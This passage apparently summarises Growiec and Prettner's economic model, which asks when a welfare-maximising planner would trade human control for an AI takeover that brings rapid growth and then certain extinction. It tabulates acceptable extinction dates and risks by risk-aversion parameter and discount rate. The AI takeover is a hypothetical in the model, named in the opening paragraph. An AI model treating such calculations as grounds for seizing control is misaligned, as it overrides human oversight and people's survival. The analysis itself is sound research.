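The speed of change matters to the people who live through it, even when it doesn't affect the odds of survival. Growiec and Prettner try to work out how much it matters by comparing two futures. In one, people stay in charge and their consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. In the other, an AI takes over, consumption grows by 30% a year, and everyone dies on a known date. They ask how distant that date would have to be for a planner who cares about human welfare to choose the second future.

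The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, measured by a number $\theta$. At $\theta=1$, doubling people's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare, however rich they are. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and no amount of wealth can lift welfare beyond a certain ceiling. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept if the alternative were rapid growth forever. With welfare discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

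| $\theta$ | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

They prefer values of $\theta$ above 1, which fit most studies of how people behave. The two figures for $\theta=1.5$ agree. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing all of it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Their text gives 0.0028%, but the table here uses 0.28% because their own table gives the proportion as 0.0028.

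A government that reasoned like this planner might build the AI if it expected extinction after two centuries but refuse if it expected extinction after ten years, even though extinction would be equally certain in both cases. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, the deaths of people two centuries from now count for very little. Lowering the rate to 0.2% moves the earliest acceptable extinction date for $\theta=1.5$ from 196 years to about 3,600 years. Without discounting, the planner would never accept extinction.
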